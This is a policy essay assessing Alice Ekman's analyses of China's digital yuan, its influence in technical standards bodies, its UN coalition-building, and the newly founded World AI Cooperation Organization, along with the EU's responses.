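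The digital yuan has grown much faster. Ekman expected it to replace some of the cash in circulation and to let the central bank follow people's payments without asking payment companies for data. The state news agency Xinhua reports in *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026) that people and companies had made 4.3 billion transactions worth about 31 trillion yuan by the end of September 2026. On 1 January 2026 the central bank changed the currency from a substitute for cash into something closer to a bank deposit.

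In September 2026 the number of digital yuan transactions was 12% higher than a year earlier, while their value was 123% higher. The average payment therefore doubled, from about 9,400 yuan to about 18,800 yuan (roughly $2,800), so the growth comes more from large transfers than from shopping. The 99.67 million transactions that month are also few for China, at about one for every 14 inhabitants. The digital yuan may give the state a detailed view of some business payments, but for monitoring daily life it still adds little to Alipay and WeChat Pay, which handled 90% of digital payments when Ekman wrote.

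Ekman had good reason to doubt that the digital yuan would displace the dollar. In 2021 the yuan made up about 2% of the world's foreign exchange reserves and the dollar nearly 60%. She pointed out that new technology would not change this while China restricted the flow of capital across its borders. She thought China might promote the digital yuan through Belt and Road loans, and that countries under American sanctions might welcome a way to avoid the dollar.

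The main test so far is mBridge, a platform on which banks settle international payments directly in central bank digital currencies. China founded the project in February 2021 with Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong. The Bank for International Settlements, which had helped develop it, withdrew in October 2024. Wu (2026), in *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform’s largest transfers yet*, lists the central banks of mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Thailand as members and reports that total transactions had passed 600 billion yuan ($88.6 billion) by late June 2026.

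This is a substantial sum, but less than a third of what was spent or transferred in digital yuan in September 2026 alone. More than 95% of mBridge transactions up to November 2025 used the digital yuan, according to China Daily's *Digital yuan use gathering pace* (2026), so a platform built for several currencies mostly handles one. Several of the newest examples in the same article are payments to Macau, which is part of China. China Daily also quotes Miao Yanliang, chief economist at a Chinese investment bank, calling interoperability between countries' payment systems the key challenge. Beijing is still adding ways to make cross-border payments. *China accelerates digital yuan push as 26 banks join new cross-border platform* (Li, 2026) reports that 26 banks, some of them operating in Brazil, Qatar and Thailand, joined another platform for cross-border digital yuan payments in June 2026.

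### How standards bodies decide

Payment systems in different countries can connect only if they follow common specifications, which no government can set alone. *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics* (Ferreira Gomes, Okano-Heijmans et al., 2025), a study for the Dutch institute Clingendael, explains how the main standards bodies work.

In the ITU each country has one vote, whatever its size or technical ability, which favours governments with many diplomatic friends. Each country also has one vote in ISO and the IEC, cast by its national standards organisation. Engineers draft the text in technical committees, and a draft normally passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The country that provides a committee's secretariat organises the work and helps set the agenda. 3GPP, the mobile network body,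 seeks consensus among its member companies and institutes. If that fails, a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast. The regional organisations that make up 3GPP then adopt the result, while the ITU sets general requirements and approves the standards that meet them.

Under these rules, China cannot impose a standard on its own. It has to persuade other countries in the ITU, ISO and the IEC, and foreign companies in 3GPP.

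### Chinese influence and technical strength

Ferreira Gomes and colleagues give the following figures for ISO in March 2025:

| Country | Committees it takes part in | Secretariats |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 721 | 134 |
| United States | 562 | 92 |
| China | 778 | 90 |
| Japan | 665 | 84 |
| France | 651 | 82 |
| United Kingdom | 702 | 76 |

China takes part in more committees than any other country on the list but ranks third in secretariats. An undated earlier count in SESEC's *Participation in ISO* put it sixth, with 68. In 2019 Chinese companies sent the ITU 830 technical specifications for wired communications, more than Japan, the United States and South Korea combined. Quantity is a doubtful measure, because Chinese authorities reward companies for contributing. Participants told Ferreira Gomes and colleagues that the volume of contributions could slow committees down and that their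 quality was not always high.

Many specialists think China's influence simply follows its technical strength. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) compared more than two decades of ISO and IEC data with several measures of national innovation. The number of leadership positions China held had grown between five and 17 times, depending on the type of position. The study found that this rise mostly reflected China's economic growth and innovation, and that European countries held more posts than their own innovation would justify. It found no sign yet that China had captured or distorted the two organisations. ECFR's *The tech standards that shape the future* adds that companies widely adopt a standard only if it benefits them technically or economically, so politically motivated standards are hard to spread.

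In 2019 Huawei led an attempt at the ITU to promote a "New Internet Protocol", the best-known political proposal. Critics feared it would make the internet less open and less decentralised. The attempt failed because other countries resisted it and the proposal lacked technical detail.

Still, Chinese standards do not always succeed on technical strength alone. ECFR mentions cases of coordinated voting to push them through, though it considers these exceptions. European and other practitioners told Ferreira Gomes and colleagues that participants align their votes even though the rules forbid it, and that China sometimes persuades others to side with it. Chinese companies face pressure to vote together but do not always do so. In 3GPP in 2016, the Chinese computer maker Lenovo at first supported a coding method for 5G that the American company Qualcomm preferred to Huawei's, and later voted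 with Huawei. When the story spread in China in 2018, internet users accused Lenovo of betraying its country, and Lenovo's founder replied that Chinese companies should stand together. By then, 3GPP had adopted both methods, for different parts of the signal.

China's posts and proposals in standards bodies give Ekman's argument limited support. They confirm that Beijing wants to write rules and has organised itself to do so, with ministries, subsidies and about 870 national committees that follow the work of ISO and the IEC. But a growing technological power without a Communist Party would also gain posts. The argument would be stronger if Chinese delegates regularly won votes for designs that have no technical advantage but help governments watch or censor people. The New Internet Protocol is the closest case.

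Artificial intelligence may offer more such cases, because its standards address issues such as fairness and trustworthiness. So far, the evidence is more about agendas than values. ISO and the IEC develop AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 1, which met in Chengdu in November 2025. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* counts 29 Chinese experts among more than 100 delegates, led by a vice president of a standards institute under China's industry ministry. The Chinese experts promoted a new group on neuromorphic computing, which uses chips modelled on the brain. This looks like the BSN director's strategy of entering a field before anyone dominates it. The American standards organisation, meanwhile, runs the secretariat of JTC 1's subcommittee on AI.

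### Advice to the EU and what followed

Ekman's advice to the EU starts with terminology, as in her work on the definition gap. She thinks that calling a centrally controlled ledger a "blockchain" creates confusion, and that the EU should adopt its own definition, perhaps one that excludes "non-transparent and centrally controlled systems". This would help member states recognise networks that threaten their sovereignty and find partners who use the term in the same way.

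The advice is hard to follow because Europe has a permissioned blockchain of its own. Governments approve the nodes of the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure, a network for cross-border public services that 21 member states and Norway agreed to build in 2018. A European definition would therefore have to distinguish blockchains by their transparency and by who holds power over the ledger, which are matters of degree. Ekman also uses terms loosely, calling the digital yuan a "cryptocurrency" although the central bank creates and controls it. EU lawmakers chose a neutral definition in their 2023 regulation on crypto-assets. It covers any record of transactions that a set of nodes shares and synchronises through a consensus mechanism, so a Chinese permissioned blockchain would qualify.

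She also wanted the EU to develop the public-service network more ambitiously, because China was exploring blockchain for government while Europeans concentrated on finance. In 2024 a group of member states founded a consortium, Europeum, to take over the network, so the work continues with fewer countries than signed up in 2018.

Ekman urged the EU to be more active in international and industry standards bodies. The European Commission published a standardisation strategy in February 2022, with priorities that included chips, hydrogen, data exchange and training experts. The EU revised its standardisation regulation the same year, giving national standards organisations the decisive role when the Commission asks European bodies for a standard. This reduced the influence of American and Chinese companies in ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. A High-Level Forum began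 work in 2023 to set priorities.

These measures mostly protect Europe's own system. ECFR criticises the forum for looking inwards and for lacking foreign policy expertise. Ferreira Gomes and colleagues found that most member states had neither plans nor money for a larger role abroad. In May 2025 the Commission announced that it would revise the regulation again in 2026. Since European countries already hold many posts, they might gain more from coordinating the experts they have than from seeking more posts.

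Ekman's last recommendation was to move quickly on a digital euro and make it as anonymous as cash. Matsui (2025) observes in *Europe could win the battle for the future of digital money* that the EU now backs both a central bank currency and private cryptocurrencies, whereas China and the United States have each chosen only one of the two. Progress on the digital euro has been slow. The Commission proposed a law in June 2023, and in October 2025 the European Central Bank said that it could issue the currency in 2029 if legislators adopted the law in 2026. Under the proposal, only the payer and the payee would know the details of offline payments, which comes close to what Ekman asked for. Online payments would be less private because banks would still check them for money laundering, but the central bank would not be able to identify who made them.

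## Coalitions at the United Nations and the rules for technology

Each country has one vote in the ITU, so a government that wants to change the rules there needs the support of many others. In *China and the battle of coalitions*, Ekman (2022) examines how Beijing wins such support across the UN. EUISS published the study in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Partners instead of allies

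In November 2014 Xi told a foreign policy conference in Beijing that China should make more friends and "build a global network of partners" while remaining non-aligned. He calls these partners the "circle of friends". China's only alliance treaty, with North Korea, dates from 1961, and Beijing does not officially call even that relationship an alliance.

Ekman bases her explanation partly on conversations in Beijing, Shanghai and Paris between 2016 and 2019. Chinese leaders think alliances are outdated and too binding, because an ally may have to fight or pay for a country it disagrees with. They also resent America's alliances, especially NATO. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens, and the Chinese government has never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

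Partners have fewer obligations to each other than allies do. China does not promise to defend its partners or ask them to defend it. It wants their support, or at least their silence, on Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Taiwan and the South China Sea.

Ekman calls this method informal, fast-paced and multilayered. It is informal because China prefers loose partnerships and non-binding Belt and Road memoranda to treaties, and fast-paced because the work has sped up since 2014. It is multilayered because China also builds links below and above the level of governments. For example, the ports of Marseille and Shanghai became partners in 2018, and most UN agencies have signed memoranda or letters of intent on the Belt and Road. The Party also maintains contacts with foreign parties, from communists to the far right. An American ally can join one of these arrangements without taking sides.

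Russia is at the centre of the network. On 4 February 2022 Xi and Putin issued a joint statement, which Ekman reprints in full, declaring that their friendship had "no limits". Much of it is about NATO and nuclear weapons, but the two governments also defend each state's right to regulate its own "national segments" of the internet, ask for a larger role for the ITU in internet governance, and promise closer contact on artificial intelligence.

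### From equipment to votes

Ekman argues that technology helps to build the coalition because buyers of 5G networks and users of China's Beidou satellite system become locked in to their supplier, as she described with smart cities. She thinks the tie is strongest where an authoritarian government uses Chinese surveillance and censorship tools to stay in power. A customer may also later buy military technology and become a security partner.

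Along with equipment, China provides training courses that carry a political message. In 2019 it invited officials from developing countries to a seminar called "China's Experience, China's Social System and Public Policy". At the UN, Chinese diplomats lobby for a definition of human rights that puts prosperity and economic development first, which brings the disagreement over what the term means into international texts. In their joint statement, China and Russia say that states should protect human rights according to "the specific situation in each country". A government that accepts this has less reason to object to a network of police cameras on privacy grounds.

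Chinese diplomats had to learn how to gather votes. Marc Limon, who heads a think tank on human rights diplomacy, told Ekman that China "was just really bad at it" and recalled a failed attempt to amend a resolution in 2011. Observers noticed a change in 2012 and 2013, when Chinese delegates began attending and speaking at meetings of every size.

### Counting friends

Most of the figures in the study are counts of signatures on joint statements, not votes. In July 2020 Belarus read a statement to the UN Human Rights Council praising China's measures in Xinjiang, with 46 countries listed as supporters, including China. In March 2021 Belarus spoke for 70 countries on Hong Kong. Three months later, more than 40 countries led by Canada urged China to give the UN's human rights chief immediate access to Xinjiang, and Beijing answered with a longer list of supporters. Ekman gives the number of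 countries on that list as more than 60 in one place, 65 in another and 69 on a map. Chinese media reported a total of over 90 by adding countries that planned to speak separately, but she found that number hard to confirm.

These lists probably overstate China's support. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told Ekman that some governments were surprised to find their names on lists Beijing had published, since they had never formally agreed. Ekman estimates that about 20 states form the hard core around China and Russia. About half of the UN's members decide issue by issue and try not to join either side. India, for instance, is close to Washington on some questions and to developing countries on others.

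Recorded votes also suggest a small core. In April 2022 the General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council, and only 24 countries, including China, voted against. China's best result came that October, when the Council rejected a debate on Xinjiang by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. The debate would have gone ahead if three of the abstaining countries had voted for it. This fits Ekman's observation that governments annoyed by Chinese pressure often stay neutral rather than turn against Beijing. The lists of signatures have kept growing, and in October 2024 Pakistan spoke for 80 countries in China's defence.

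### Whether political friends adopt Chinese technology

Ekman expects China, Russia and friendly countries to move closer together on norms for payments, internet governance, blockchain and digital currencies. This is difficult because changing a technical standard can be expensive, whereas a distant government gives up almost nothing by signing a statement about Xinjiang.

Among the buyers of Chinese surveillance systems, Zambia, Serbia and Saudi Arabia signed the 2020 statement defending China at the UN, but Kenya, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan did not. Seven countries are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that buying from China and defending it at the UN are separate decisions. The United Arab Emirates also signed, and it is now building a huge AI data centre complex with American companies and chips.

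Even political loyalty does not carry over reliably from one issue to the next. Serbia, which China calls an "iron-clad friend", voted to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council. Cambodia, another such friend, belongs to the "Group of Friends in Defense of the Charter of the United Nations", which China and Russia helped to launch in 2021, but in March 2022 it voted for the resolution demanding that Russia end its military operations in Ukraine.

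Votes on technology itself are better evidence. In 2021 China proposed a resolution on "peaceful uses" of technology, co-sponsored by Russia and aimed at Western export controls. The General Assembly passed it by 78 votes to 53. In December 2019 Russia, with Chinese support, had already won a vote of 79 to 60 to start negotiating a UN cybercrime treaty. The two countries later submitted a joint draft. Negotiations added human rights safeguards, and the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024. The EU signed it in October 2025. The coalition was large enough to start negotiations against Western opposition, but the final text also had to satisfy governments outside the coalition.

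Chinese nationals lead fewer UN specialised agencies than they did in 2020, when they led four of the 15: the ITU, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the UN Industrial Development Organization. As of late 2026, only the FAO still has a Chinese head, Qu Dongyu. A Colombian took over the civil aviation agency in August 2021 and a German took over the industrial development agency that December, both before Ekman's study appeared.

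The change at the ITU matters most for technical standards. In September 2022 its members elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to its top post over a Russian former deputy minister by 139 votes to 25. Russia's war probably hurt its candidate, so the result doesn't reliably show how popular China itself is. But the ballot was secret, and the coalition that had promised to strengthen the ITU lost by a wide margin.

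### The scenario for 2027

The study's last chapter is a scenario for 2027 that Ekman labels fictitious. In it, the United States and the EU have aligned against Russia and China. Countries under sanctions, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba, trade more with one another. They pay through Chinese and Russian alternatives to SWIFT, the messaging network that most banks use for international payments, and through their digital currencies. Visa and Mastercard no longer work in China.

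Telecommunications have also split. Each side has its own 5G and submarine cable networks, which have become incompatible. The EU mostly uses European, American and South Korean technology, while its neighbours mostly use Chinese technology, so Europe has two systems of standards. At the UN, voting has become "a loyalty test", and fewer countries are undecided.

Some of this has happened. Italy left the Belt and Road Initiative in 2023, the year Ekman gave, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO. China and Russia have also moved closer. ECFR's *Great changes unseen* calls it "entirely improbable" that Russia could have kept up even its slow advance in Ukraine without Chinese support. In mid-2026 China Observers described reports, based on European intelligence, that China had secretly trained about 200 Russian soldiers, including in drone warfare. The partnership still has limits. Putin left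 China in spring 2026 without a final agreement on the Power of Siberia 2 gas pipeline, as EUISS noted in a commentary before the June G7 summit in Évian.

The forecast of separate payment systems has been less accurate. Russia and China now settle most of their trade in their own currencies, but they can do that without a common technical standard. Mastercard began processing domestic payments in China in 2024. The mBridge platform includes several partners of the United States but neither Russia nor Iran. In telecommunications, the common 5G specifications are still in place.

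Ekman was most wrong about the West. She stated her assumption that Xi and Putin would still be in power in 2027, but her scenario depends just as much on the United States continuing Joe Biden's policies. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a General Assembly resolution on Ukraine that European governments supported, while China abstained. In November 2026 Donald Trump met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen. Analysts quoted in AFP's *Xi-Putin-Trump summit* (2026) thought the meeting was light on substance but "immensely symbolic". The subjects included nuclear weapons, UN reform and the cancellation of international arrest warrants.

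The scenario also oversimplifies the undecided countries' position. It describes the 40 states that abstained or voted against the March 2022 resolution on Ukraine as a "loyal group" that Beijing and Moscow could cultivate. India was one of the 40, but Ekman uses it elsewhere as her example of a country that belongs to neither side. She is more careful in her summary, where she calls the outcome of the "battle of coalitions" unpredictable.

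### A sharper warning in 2025 and 2026

Ekman continued the argument in her 2022 book *Dernier vol pour Pékin* ("Last Flight to Beijing"), which, according to EUISS, is about China's efforts to widen its circle of friends. Her public statements have become more urgent since then.

After Trump and Xi met in October 2025, Ekman told French radio that the world was in "a period of transition". According to EUISS's summary of the interview, she said China and the United States still depended on each other and could both use that as leverage, but China was also forming a "dangerous coalition" with Russia, Iran and North Korea. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026, EUISS reports, she said China believed it had to surpass the United States and needed a coalition to do so, "particularly with Russia". Beijing's target date for surpassing the United States is 2049, the centenary of the People's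 Republic.

Ekman also changed her mind about China's "strategic ambiguity". In 2022 she had described it as one of China's strengths, because it let Beijing work with American allies. In a later interview with the magazine *Marianne*, quoted by EUISS, she said that the ambiguity was over and that China was siding with Putin's Russia and the Iran of the Revolutionary Guards. This fairly describes China's position on wars and sanctions, but in trade and technology Beijing still deals with almost everyone.

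She has become pessimistic about Europe and America. She told *L'Express* that a common transatlantic strategy on China would make sense but was unrealistic under Trump, according to EUISS. In *When China and Russia jointly exploit Trump's weaknesses* (2026), a commentary written after the Shenzhen summit, she called the meeting a wake-up call for Europe. She is right that division in the West makes China's coalition relatively stronger, but an American president who negotiates with both Xi and Putin does not fit easily into a contest between two camps.

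### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Artificial intelligence is a recent test case, because China has founded an international organisation for it. Ekman wrote little about AI governance in the 2022 study. In her scenario, China and Russia promote new AI norms through the UN, as their joint statement suggested they would. The EUISS commentary on the Évian summit went further by urging the G7 to launch "an ambitious normative agenda" on AI and technology.

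China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 but did not secure formal approval for it that year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the organisation, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that it will promote cooperation and global governance and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Three days after the signing, the state broadcaster's article *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (CGTN, 2026) applied Xi's phrase to AI governance.

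The founders include ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. China can therefore bring governments into a technology institution that it hosts. But 29 is less than half the number that signed the Xinjiang statement in June 2021, which suggests that many of China's political friends are slower to join an organisation than to sign a text, though others may still join.

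The members are also more varied than the term "anti-Western coalition" implies. Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan are founders, but none signed the 2020 statement on Xinjiang. France had invited Brazil to the G7 summit a month earlier. Serbia may soon show how well such ties survive a change of government. After its election in autumn 2026, Bojana Zorić wrote for EUISS that democratic change might not bring an immediate geopolitical realignment.

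Governments have sometimes backed both Washington and Beijing on AI rules. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both without a vote, and each country co-sponsored the other's text. The Trump administration has since rejected global governance of AI, which gives China more room to lead. It would be strong evidence for Ekman's argument if the Shanghai organisation's members adopted common technical rules there and then voted for them together in the ITU or ISO.

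### Advice to Europe

Ekman advises the EU to look beyond "like-minded" partners, choose the norms it most wants to defend, and gather a varied group of countries to support each one, without asking them to take sides between China and the United States. Chinese diplomats tend to repeat the same approach in different institutions, so she thinks European diplomats could learn to anticipate it if they had more staff and money.

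This advice suits a UN in which half the members decide issue by issue. It fits less well with her description of a struggle between democracies and authoritarian states, because many of the countries whose votes Europe would need are not democracies. She also does not say what Europe should offer them in return.

Other specialists want to include China in some of the rule-making. Tom Abram, who studies China's role in AI governance at the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris, gave an interview titled *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (ISDP, 2026). In a collection from the EU & China Think-Tank Exchanges (2025), Arcesati proposes "a pragmatic approach" to cooperation on the most advanced AI models. The two strategies are compatible if the EU works with Beijing on shared dangers, such as accidents or criminal use, and competes with it over surveillance and control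 of the internet.

For technology, Ekman looks to Global Gateway, which the EU launched in December 2021 to mobilise €300 billion by 2027. She wants it to offer competitive, interoperable telecommunications networks. In October 2025 the European Commission said that it had already passed the target. The total covers transport, energy, health and education as well as digital projects, and it includes loans, guarantees and private investment that the EU expects to attract, so it does not measure how much has been built.

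The most visible digital projects are submarine cables. EllaLink, which connects Portugal and Brazil and received EU money, opened in June 2021, six months before Global Gateway began. Medusa, a cable between southern Europe and North Africa with an EU grant and a loan from the European Investment Bank, was still under construction in late 2025. Such cables can carry traffic for networks that use any manufacturer's equipment, which meets Ekman's request for interoperability, but they do not replace the Chinese equipment at either end. In her scenario, the EU raises the full €300 billion, but its neighbours still rely mainly on Chinese smart city systems and telecommunications networks.
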